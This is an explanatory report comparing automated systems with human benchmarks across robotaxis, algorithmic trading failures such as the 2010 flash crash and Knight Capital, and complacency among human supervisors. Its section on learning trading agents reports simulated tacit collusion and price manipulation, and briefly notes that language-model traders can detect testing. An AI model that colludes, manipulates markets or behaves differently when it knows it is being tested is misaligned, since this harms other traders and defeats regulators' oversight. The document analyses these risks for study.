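The 82% is Waymo's figure for injury crashes. At that level, the cars would reduce crashes even if only about a third of their passengers would otherwise have driven themselves and the rest would not have used a car. The 35% is the IIHS figure for San Francisco, which probably understates Waymo's advantage. If it were correct, robotaxis that replaced only private cars would slightly increase crashes, because the extra miles they drive empty would outweigh their lower crash rate per mile. Empty miles matter most for a company whose cars are only a little safer than human drivers.

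A safe car adds as much to congestion as a dangerous one, because it takes up the same amount of road. A passenger who takes a Waymo instead of their own car causes about 79% more driving for the same trip, minus any miles they would have driven looking for parking. The total effect on a city is probably small for now, because Waymo does only a tiny share of all driving. But Streetsblog California reports that robotaxi trips and miles in the state have grown by an average of 15% a month since August 2023, which doubles them about every five months.

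Mileage reports can't show whether a passenger would otherwise have taken the bus, so they can't be used to decide which row of the table Waymo belongs in. The long-run effects are known only from forecasts. Gioino describes a common expectation that driverless vehicles will increase total driving, as commuters accept longer trips and trucks run around the clock. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting*, cite several modelling studies in which automation adds travel and empty miles, and others in which it reduces delays.

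One model simulates companies that run both driverless and human-driven taxis, and passengers who choose between a taxi and driving alone. It can help explain how prices and routes affect traffic, but it assumes that everyone has a car, so it leaves out people who would otherwise walk or take a bus, whose taxi trips add the most traffic.

### How people drive near the cars

Few studies have looked at how people change their driving around automated cars, and most are small field experiments, according to *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025). In one by Soni and colleagues, 18 people accepted smaller gaps in traffic near automated cars and left less time between their own car and another. In another, by Zhao and colleagues, drivers behaved differently only if they could see that the car ahead was automated, which suggests they were responding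 to what they believed about the car rather than to how it drove.

Recordings of real traffic partly support this. Zhang and colleagues, using data that included Lyft's self-driving cars, found that drivers kept shorter and steadier headways behind automated cars than behind human-driven ones. Shorter headways leave less time to brake. At 30 miles per hour, cutting the headway from 2 seconds to 1.5 puts a driver about 7 metres closer to the car in front. The steadier headways may mean that drivers find automated cars easier to predict, which should make driving safer.

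So far, closer following does not seem to have led people to hit Waymo's cars more often than they hit each other's. But a driver who gets used to cutting in front of cautious Waymos might try it with a human driver who doesn't give way, and Waymo's record wouldn't include the resulting crash. There is no direct evidence that this happens.

Chung and colleagues analyzed 7,636 lane changes recorded by Waymo's cars in several US cities. They used an algorithm to sort vehicles into a cooperative group and a less cooperative one, based on features such as how long a lane change took. Automated cars were more often in the cooperative group, both when changing lanes and when another vehicle moved in front of them. The researchers also estimated how often drivers faced a social dilemma, in which giving way improves safety overall but lets a pushier driver take advantage. By their estimate, the driver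 moving over faced this dilemma in about 4% of lane changes, and the driver behind faced it in 11%.

These results are at least based on real driving. The study's most hopeful finding is that drivers become more cooperative over time whatever the share of automated cars, but it comes from a simulation of repeated encounters. The recordings last 20 seconds each, too short to show whether anyone's habits change over months. Chung and colleagues also warn that the data contain inaccuracies, and they present the study mainly as a method.

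### Smoother traffic

Automated cars might also improve the driving of people behind them. On a busy road, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and a wave of stopping and starting travels back through the traffic. In an experiment published in 2018, Stern and colleagues had more than 20 cars drive around a circular track. These waves appeared even though nothing was blocking the track, and the researchers then damped them by controlling the speed of one car.

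The car measurably benefited the mixed system, and comparing that car with a human driver would have missed most of the benefit. But a circular track has no traffic lights or junctions, and the researchers had programmed the car specifically to smooth the flow of traffic.

In a later field experiment by Mahdinia and colleagues, which Chung and colleagues summarise, nine drivers followed an automated car that either copied a human driver's speeds or chose its own. The results suggested that automated cars can make traffic steadier, save fuel and lower the risk of a crash. Nine drivers could not have had enough crashes to count, so the crash risk must be an estimate from how they drove. The experiment also can't show how far the benefit would spread through a city, because the drivers followed only one car.

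Robotaxis may not smooth the traffic around them. Their makers have good commercial reasons to give passengers a smooth ride, which could also help the drivers behind. But a Waymo that brakes gently on a clear road could still disrupt traffic on the next street by waiting in a lane to pick someone up.

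## Flash crashes in markets traded by people and algorithms

Driverless cars still share the road mostly with human drivers, but in financial markets algorithms have traded with each other for decades. A flash crash is a very fast, large fall in market prices that mostly reverses within minutes or hours. On several occasions, prices have collapsed and recovered before most people understood what was happening.

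Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, which lists how much people and programs are offering to buy or sell and at what price. Suppose the best offers to buy a share are for 100 shares at $20.00 and 300 at $19.90. Someone who sells 50 shares gets $20.00 for each. Someone who sells 400 at once uses up both offers, and the next seller has to accept a lower one. A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts without moving the price much. Market makers supply much of this liquidity by offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. The difference, called the spread, is their pay for holding the shares until somebody wants them.

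High-frequency traders do a similar job with very fast computers, often with no obligation to continue when trading gets difficult.

### 6 May 2010

The US regulators of shares and futures, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), jointly investigated the best-known flash crash. Their staff published the findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

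The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it owned. It used an algorithm with a target of selling 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the full sale would finish.

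High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. According to Liberty Street Economics (2012), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, these firms generally don't hold contracts for long because they make their money from the spread. After buying for a few minutes, they began selling in competition with the fund. Other firms bought E-minis and offset the purchases by selling shares or index funds at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market.

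In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the fast traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. They were selling many of the contracts back and forth to each other. This raised the trading volume, and the fund set its selling speed by volume alone.

By 2:45:28 p.m., offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its price before the fall.

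Individual shares did worse. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., buyers and sellers made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many of the orders came from ordinary investors, some of whom had told their brokers to sell automatically if the price fell. A few sold shares for a penny each. The exchanges later cancelled only the trades that were at least 60% off, so an investor who had sold at half price had to bear the loss. Like the people in the truck near the Golden Gate Bridge, these investors had no dealings with the company whose machine started the trouble.

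### Selling in proportion to volume

Tying sales to volume is sensible if volume shows how many people want to buy. It stops being sensible when the seller's own contracts add to the volume. Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the fund sells changes hands *n* times before it reaches a buyer who keeps it. Then:

Volume this minute = 10,000 + *n* × 9% × volume last minute

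If *n* is below about 11, volume settles at 10,000 ÷ (1 − 0.09*n*). Above that, it keeps growing until the buyers run out.

| Times each contract changes hands | Volume per minute settles at | The fund sells per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,989 | 989 |
| 6 | 21,739 | 1,957 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 12 | No limit | More every minute |

The fund sells about nine times as fast in the third row as in the first, though nobody besides the fast traders wants any more contracts. Testing the algorithm on recorded prices and volumes would have missed this, because other traders can't respond to its sales in recorded data.

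The numbers above are invented, and the real feedback may have been weaker. Before the pause, the fund sold about 35,000 contracts, or 2,600 a minute on average. It sold the other 40,000 much faster, by about 2:51 p.m., while prices were rising. Fast selling alone therefore can't explain the fall. The fall also required a shortage of buyers, and the pause gave buyers time to come back.

### What the fast traders did

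In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied every E-mini trade during stock market hours on 6 May and the three days before, using records that identified the account on each side. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold all day while holding very little. They classed the 16 most active of these accounts as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. On the three ordinary days, the high-frequency traders did about 34% of all trading.

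These firms traded heavily but could absorb only a small part of the 75,000 contracts the fund was selling. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the two groups together never held more than 6,000.

To test whether either group behaved differently as prices fell, Kirilenko and colleagues then measured how each group's holdings moved with prices, second by second, on the ordinary days and during the crash. They found a significant change for the slower market makers but not for the high-frequency traders. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further. These traders always sell off their holdings quickly, but this time there were few buyers.

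The falling phase lasted only 808 seconds, so the test could have missed a modest change in the fast traders' behaviour. The data also cover only completed trades, so they can't show who cancelled their offers to buy. But if the fast traders' behaviour didn't change, a test of each one on 5 May would have accurately described how it behaved during the crash and given nobody a reason to worry.

A contest between a fast algorithm and a human trader could reward behavior that harms the market. On the ordinary days, high-frequency traders made 34% of the purchases that accepted a standing offer to sell, but they bought 58% of the last 100 contracts sold before a price increase. They were buying from slower traders who hadn't yet raised their prices. In a contest this counts as skill, but the profit comes from the slower traders, who may protect themselves by offering less or charging more.

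### The argument over causes

People still disagree about what caused the crash. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's algorithm never submitted orders that would trade immediately against orders already in the book. If so, it only waited for buyers and could hardly have driven prices down. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the fund's trades, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. Traders normally buy whichever is cheaper, the E-mini or the matching index fund. Menkveld and Yueshen thought this may have stopped, which would have removed many of the E-mini's buyers. Easley and colleagues found that the pattern of orders showed warning signs hours before the fall.

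In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing. Spoofing means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. The authorities alleged that he had done this on days including 6 May 2010 and had contributed to that day's crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

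The official report and the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues agree on a lot, but they aren't independent, since the report drew partly on an early version of the paper.

Several of these explanations could be true together. Kirilenko and colleagues interpret their results using a model by Huang and Wang, in which staying in the market all the time is costly, so market makers keep too little capacity to absorb a sudden rush of sellers. A crash can then happen without any bad news. On this view, the buyers' limited capacity matters more than who was selling.

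### Would a human trader have done better?

In the previous year, the fund had made another sale of at least this size, using a mixture of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, but only about 20 minutes on 6 May. Comparing the two plans would have shown that the new one had no rule for slowing down if the price collapsed.

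Comparing the algorithm with people could have given a warning, but only if it covered how each would handle a very large order on a bad day. The more obvious comparison, of average trading costs on ordinary days, might well have favoured the algorithm. Neither comparison would have predicted what the fast traders would do with the contracts.

The figures for holdings would have been more useful. On 5 May, anyone with the account records could have worked out that the market's professional intermediaries usually held a few thousand contracts at most, and asked what would happen if a customer tried to sell 75,000 quickly. This would have tested the mixed system with little effort. But only the exchange and the regulators had the records, and they would have seen the risk only if someone had thought to ask about speed, since the earlier sale had gone through without a crash.

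### Knight Capital

The loss at Knight Capital, a large US broker, is much easier to explain. On 1 August 2012, Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to code that the company had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

Knight's order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, ran on eight servers. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on only seven of them. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on old code still present on the eighth server, so when orders arrived with the switch on, that server ran the old code.

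The old code had originally counted the shares traded and stopped once an order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counting function to another part of the program without retesting the old code. The server therefore kept sending orders after the customer orders were complete. Knight's router made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 for each order.

Knight missed several chances to prevent or reduce the loss. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router. Nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. Once the bad trades began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This turned on the old code there too, so all eight servers now had the fault. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit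 of $2 million, but the limit wasn't connected to the router, and Knight ended up with positions worth several billion dollars.

SEC investigators concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the failure at Knight. Knight could also have compared the orders leaving the router with those coming in. Neither check requires knowing how other traders behave, so the case supports testing machines by themselves.

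Comparing the router with a human trader would also have worked, provided that Knight had tested the eighth server, because a human trader knows to stop buying once an order is full. But the router's past record would have been misleading, because a good average record for a piece of software is little evidence about a copy that differs from the rest. The router handled around 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, and seven of its eight copies were correct on the morning of the accident.

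Other traders felt the effects too. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some people got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones. This makes harm in markets harder to add up than harm on roads, where nobody gains from a collision. A mixed-system test that counted only the market's total gains and losses would miss much of the damage, because other traders' gains offset many of the losses.

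Knight had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for the 2012 failure. Daniel Hawke, who ran the SEC's market abuse unit, said brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned, and what would limit the harm.

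### Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a trader at a London-based subsidiary of Citigroup meant to sell shares worth $58 million. A typing mistake turned this into an order for $444 billion, more than 7,600 times as much. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the order got as far as it did. (The PRA is the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.)

The order-entry system produced 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, which showed only the first 18 lines. Sixty-five of the warnings were hard blocks that the trader couldn't override. The trader dismissed the rest without reading them, which the system allowed. The system had no hard block on the total value of an order, although Citigroup's New York desk for the same kind of trading had one.

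The hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the order, and the remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, according to FX News Group's *FCA fines Citigroup Global Markets Limited £27.7M*. The PRA puts the amount that reached the algorithm's system at $196 billion. The algorithm sold the shares in portions, and had sold $1.4 billion when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order about 15 minutes later. Fortune (2024) reports that major European share indices fell by more than 4% and that the mistake cost the bank $48 million. The PRA says only that the sales coincided with a sharp short-term movement in several indices.

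Here the algorithm followed its instructions and even limited the damage, since it had sold less than 1% of the shares it received. But it did not question an order to sell $189 billion of European shares, when most human brokers would surely have phoned to ask if it was a mistake. A comparison with people would have revealed this weakness if it had included absurd orders, but on normal orders alone the algorithm could have matched or beaten the broker every time.

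The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each of its software systems separately but never testing how a trade would flow through all of them. Sending a fake order for hundreds of billions of dollars through copies of the whole chain would probably have revealed the missing limit. Such a test covers people and several machines together, but only within one company. It doesn't require anyone to predict how the rest of the market will respond, so it is much easier than the sort of test that would have helped on 6 May 2010.

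An accident at the same company in May 2018 should have been a warning. A client wanted to move shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the same price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff saw that the purchase had failed and sent part of it again, but they didn't notice the rejected sale until the auction had closed. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed the price up, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The monitoring system didn't show that the two orders belonged together.

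The PRA fined the subsidiary £33.9 million. The FCA (2024), Britain's financial conduct regulator, fined it another £27.8 million and said that the errors had risked creating a disorderly market.

### Algorithms on ordinary days

Algorithms appear to make trading cheaper most of the time, which a list of accidents doesn't show. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) studied a change at the New York Stock Exchange, which began to publish its best prices automatically in 2003. The change reached some stocks before others and helped algorithms more than people, who couldn't read updates that quickly. This let the researchers separate the effect of algorithmic trading from other things happening in the market. Spreads narrowed as algorithmic trading increased, especially for large companies.

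Narrower spreads benefit everyone who trades, including people who have never used an algorithm. Comparing one algorithm with one human trader wouldn't reveal this positive spillover. The savings could be large. In an invented example, algorithms that cut costs by a hundredth of 1% in a market with $100 billion of trades a day would save traders $10 million a day, or $2.5 billion over 250 trading days. Traders could be better off overall despite an occasional flash crash, though the people who lose in the crash may not be the ones who saved.

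The study also complicates the case for mixed-system tests, because a test of the whole system can miss a rare failure as easily as a test of one machine if it averages only over ordinary days. Hendershott and colleagues measured costs across the whole market and got a good result, but that result would have given a regulator no warning of 6 May. They pointed out that markets were fairly calm when the exchange made the change, and that algorithms might not help as much in turbulent ones.

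In *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018), Brogaard and colleagues examined what fast traders on the Nasdaq exchange did when a share price moved unusually far within seconds. On average, the fast traders went against the movement, for example by buying when others were rushing to sell. The researchers found little evidence that fast traders caused such movements. But when several stocks moved sharply at once, the fast traders took more liquidity than they supplied.

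A fast trader can help when a single stock is in trouble because its other positions are fine. When many stocks fall together, it and its competitors may reach their limits in all of them at once. Extreme movements are more common in single stocks, so an average over all extreme movements makes fast traders look more dependable than they are in a general crash.

Markets run by people have crashed too. On 28 May 1962, with no trading algorithms involved, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell 5.7%, and it recovered the whole loss within three days. On 19 October 1987 it fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Part of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a strategy in which investors sell more futures as prices fall. Computers calculated how much to sell, but people on the trading floor carried out many of the orders. Prices took more than a year to recover, so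 this wasn't a flash crash, but it had a similar feedback loop. Selling that seemed prudent for each investor pushed prices down further, which prompted more selling.

These crashes show that a fair human benchmark for market stability must include some crashes. That benchmark is almost impossible to calculate, because big crashes are rare and markets in 1962 and 1987 differed from today's in size, rules and what people traded. Nobody knows how many flash crashes a modern market would have if only people traded in it, so it is equally hard to prove that algorithms have made crashes more frequent or less frequent. The clearest difference is speed. In 1962 a broker had time to decide whether to keep selling, while on 6 May 2010 the steepest part of the fall was over in a few minutes.

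### Trading halts

A safeguard at the Chicago exchange that runs the E-mini market triggered the pause on 6 May. It stopped trading when waiting orders would have moved the price by more than six index points, a little over half a percent. During the pause, people and programs could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The exchange then held a short auction to find a new starting price.

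The five-second trading pause worked by giving buyers time to see the low price and respond, without improving any of the trading algorithms. It would therefore look useless in a test of any single algorithm.

The US stock market had no such pause for individual shares in May 2010. Regulators introduced one within weeks and later replaced it with moving limits on how far each share's price could go before trading stopped.

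Halts can also cause problems when many happen together. On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, US exchanges halted trading almost 1,300 times in more than 470 shares and funds. An index fund's price depends on the shares it holds, so with some of those shares halted, traders found it hard to tell what a fund was worth, and many stopped offering to buy. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held. Each halt followed its rule, so this was an interaction failure among the safeguards.

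### Trading programs that learn

The programs in these accidents followed instructions that people had written. Newer programs can learn their own strategies by trial and error, which raises the question of what happens when several learn in the same market. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) summarises two sets of 2025 simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, finance researchers in Philadelphia and Hong Kong.

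Their trading agents use a method called Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table with a value for every action it could take in every situation, such as buying a lot or a little after good news. The value is the profit the agent expects. After each trade, it updates the entry, roughly as follows:

New value = (1 − *w*) × old value + *w* × latest result

Here *w* is the weight given to new experience, and the latest result includes the profit expected from the situation that follows. An agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but sometimes tries another at random in case it is better. It does this less often over time.

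The simulated market contains several of these agents, a market maker who sets prices, some investors who trade at random, and some long-term investors who don't follow the news. The agents receive information about what an asset is worth and decide how heavily to trade on it. If they all buy heavily after good news, the price jumps and leaves little profit for any of them. Each makes more if they all buy lightly, but then each has an incentive to buy heavily while the others hold back, which is the usual problem in a cartel.

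The agents can't message each other, and nobody has told them to cooperate, but they still earn more than they would by competing. They do this in two different ways, depending on how much random trading there is.

When there is little random trading, the price shows fairly clearly whether someone has bought too much. The agents learn that if the price passes a certain point, the others will start trading heavily and everyone's profits will fall, so each holds back. This is close to what a human cartel does when it threatens to punish members who cheat.

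When there is a lot of random trading, the agents hold back because they have wrongly learned that heavy trading earns less than light trading. Suppose that heavy trading earns an average of 10, light trading earns 6, and *w* is 0.1. An agent with the right values in its table trades heavily and loses 90 through bad luck. If we ignore later profits, its new value for heavy trading is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0. Light trading now looks better, so the agent switches to it. If it has nearly stopped experimenting, it may never find out that the loss was bad luck. Several agents that make the same mistake will look as if they are cooperating. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". At moderate levels of random trading, neither mechanism works well and the agents compete more.

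Both mechanisms make the market less liquid, and prices reflect the agents' information less well. Better learning methods might correct the mistaken caution, but they could also make the agents better at punishing cheats.

In the second set of simulations, the agents can also plan ahead. Some other investors in this market buy when prices are rising. After good news, the agents push the price above what the asset is worth, sell to these investors, and let the price fall back. Here too, they do this without communicating. This result is the most relevant to flash crashes because the agents' strategy makes prices swing further than the news justifies.

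Testing one of these agents against a human trader would show how much money each made. It couldn't show collusion, which takes at least two agents, and it might rank an agent higher for having learned to manipulate prices. For this reason, Goldstein argues that studying each algorithm in isolation isn't enough.

It is less clear how far the results apply to real markets. Goldstein thinks they apply well, because people may behave differently in a laboratory but a learning algorithm has no information about whether it is in one. That is true of a simple algorithm that stores what it learns in a table of numbers, but it may not be true of traders built on language models, which can sometimes detect that they are being tested. A bigger gap in the argument is that real markets differ from simulated ones even if the agents are the same. Real markets have many more traders, their conditions change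 before anyone can finish learning them, and companies change their algorithms or switch them off when they lose money. Any of these differences could break up a pattern that took the simulated agents a long time to learn.

Goldstein also believes that people find it hard to collude without communicating, which is why regulators look for messages or evidence of intent. The record of human dealers mostly supports him. In 1994 the economists Christie and Schultz found that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices for many large stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the spread at a quarter of a dollar or more. US investigators later found that dealers had phoned to complain to colleagues who broke the pattern, so their successful collusion had left evidence. Learning agents could do the same damage without leaving any, and a law that requires proof of an agreement would then be of little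 use.

### What central banks have said

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, raised similar concerns in April 2025. It thought AI could make markets more efficient, but also that companies using similar models could take similar positions and then all sell at once in a crisis. It also warned that a model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely. The committee did not report that any such model had caused a crash.

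The European Central Bank published Goldstein's paper in 2026, but the views in it are his own. He wants regulators to reconsider rules that depend on proving communication or intent. He also acknowledges that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, which would make the Bank of England's worry hard to check. Regulators could trace every E-mini trade made on 6 May 2010 to an account, but to find out whether a hundred accounts are running versions of the same model, they would need to ask the companies.

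## People who supervise automated systems

Many companies rely on a person to catch an automated system's mistakes. Knight Capital's staff had this role, but they overlooked the early warnings and then made the fault worse. A supervised machine's safety depends on whether the supervisor notices a fault and can take over, and people may get worse at both as the machine gets better.

### Bainbridge's argument

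Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why this happens, mainly in industrial plants but with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a plant because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the jobs the designers can't work out how to automate. Those jobs are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too big to control.

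Taking over from the machine is difficult too. A skilled operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots in one direction and then the other. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a novice. The supervisor also lacks an up-to-date sense of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but nobody has that long in an emergency. Since the machine has just failed, the job probably requires more skill than usual.

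If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person can't easily tell whether a particular decision is right. Bainbridge calls checking such decisions "an impossible task". Companies may therefore need to spend the most on training supervisors for the systems that least often require human intervention. Bainbridge also worried that the first supervisors were relying on skills they had gained over years of running plants by hand, and that their successors would never learn those skills.

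The paper is a short argument with few numbers, so it doesn't show how much worse supervisors become. Psychologists later tried to measure this.

### Experiments on complacency

Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system by a person who has come to expect it to work. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that it affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

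For some participants, the system caught malfunctions at a constant rate, either high or low. For others, the rate switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant rate noticed about a third of the malfunctions the system missed, compared with about four-fifths for those whose rate kept changing.

This experiment shows that people check a machine less once its behaviour becomes predictable. It does not show that better machines make people worse supervisors, because it compared steady machines with changeable ones, and some of the steady ones missed a lot.

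When monitoring was their only task, the participants noticed failures very well, whatever the system's reliability. This may not contradict Bainbridge, who thought that people couldn't watch for long even with nothing else to do, because each session lasted only half an hour, which is about Bainbridge's limit. Failures also have to be fairly frequent in a short experiment, or there would be nothing to count. Someone who watches all day for a fault that occurs once a month has a harder job, and may well turn to other tasks.

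*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research that followed and concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. Companies are therefore unlikely to solve the problem by relying on experienced staff.

Giving the operator control from time to time seems to work better. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as a well-established way to prevent complacency. Bainbridge had suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, which would also keep skills fresh. She thought that making a machine fail more often on purpose, as the 1993 results might suggest doing, would be a mistake because operators would stop trusting it.

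Some researchers object to the concept of complacency. In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed failure doesn't prove that anyone monitored badly. If a person has three tasks and one almost never goes wrong, it makes sense to check that one rarely, and even a perfect schedule of checks will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers would have to compare how often people look with how often they ought to. Dekker and Hollnagel argued in 2004 that the explanation is often circular, because an investigator infers complacency from the missed failure and then gives complacency as its cause.

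These objections matter more for choosing a remedy than for predicting harm. A failure that nobody notices does the same damage whether the supervisor was lazy or was dividing their attention sensibly. But telling supervisors to concentrate harder won't help much in the second case.

### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike a driverless car, it had a safety driver, an employee who sat at the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. The fullest account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency that investigates accidents.)

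The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for people who cross the road away from a marked crossing.

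The software determined that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false and to give the safety driver time to take over. By then it was too late to avoid the woman, and Uber had programmed the car not to brake at full force if that would only make a crash less severe.

Uber's engineers had relied on the safety driver to handle emergencies, but she had left the driving to the software and was looking down. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put it. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four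 seconds to notice the woman and start to react in time.

Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but Uber turned it off during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

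The NTSB describes the driver's watching television at work both as deliberate distraction and as a typical effect of complacency, and both descriptions are probably right. She had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. On an earlier lap that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road and nothing had happened. Few people would try that in a car they were steering themselves. The NTSB also cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail.

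Uber made the job harder. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and that person now had to record unusual events on a tablet as well as watch the road. Uber had cameras pointing at its safety drivers, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings. The driver in the crash had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

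The fleet's crash record gave little warning. In the previous 18 months, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber. The camera recordings would have been far more useful. An hour of video is enough to show that a driver looks down a third of the time, so nobody has to wait for a crash to find out. Uber already had the cameras, so testing the driver and the automated system together in this way would have cost little.

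When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car. It also installed cameras that raised an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds, and it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift.

### Asleep at the wheel

A supervisor can also cause a crash that the machine would have avoided. In January 2026, a safety driver for May Mobility, which runs automated vehicles in several small US cities, fell asleep in Atlanta with his right hand resting on the steering wheel. Understanding AI reports that his hand prevented the car from steering. The car hit a fire hydrant, and the driver went to hospital.

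The company had had a very similar crash in Minnesota in October 2023. According to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the company's own account, an operator who was falling asleep pushed the wheel hard enough to move the car off its path but not hard enough to switch off the automation. The car went straight where the road curved. Nobody reported an injury, but the company now knew this could happen. Both cars would probably have followed the road if nobody had been touching the wheel.

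### Cars that steer and brake under supervision

More than half of the new models on sale in the United States in 2023 offered partial automation. These systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, steer the car and control its speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible for driving. They differ from driverless cars such as Waymo's, and a good record for one kind is not evidence about the other.

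A fair way to judge drivers who supervise an automated system is to compare them with people who drive similar cars without one. The benchmark is still human, but it is applied to the driver and system together instead of the machine alone. IIHS (2024) describes two such comparisons for Nissan and BMW cars, one using insurance claims and the other police records. Both found clear benefits from emergency braking, which acts only when a crash is likely. For example, Nissan Rogues with emergency braking and collision warnings had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without them.

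The insurance claims showed no significant further benefit from partial automation. The police records for Nissan at first seemed to show one. Rogues with emergency braking, collision warnings and cruise control that adjusts to the car ahead had 54% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars with none of these, and Rogues with partial automation had 62% fewer. For every 100 crashes among the unequipped cars, the first group would have 46 and the second 38, so partial automation seemed to prevent about a sixth of the remaining crashes.

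But Jessica Cicchino, the IIHS researcher who did the study, found that the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. The benefit was greatest in the dark, and Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have better headlights, which probably explains at least part of the result. For the BMWs, Cicchino found no significant effect on crashes in which a car leaves its lane.

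David Harkey of IIHS concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". The studies didn't find that it makes driving safer or more dangerous. They could easily have missed an effect in either direction, because the researchers couldn't tell whether the system was on at the time of a crash. If people use it for a tenth of their driving and crash 30% more often while it is on, their total crashes rise by only 3%. The cars were also five to 11 years old in 2024, and newer systems may do better.

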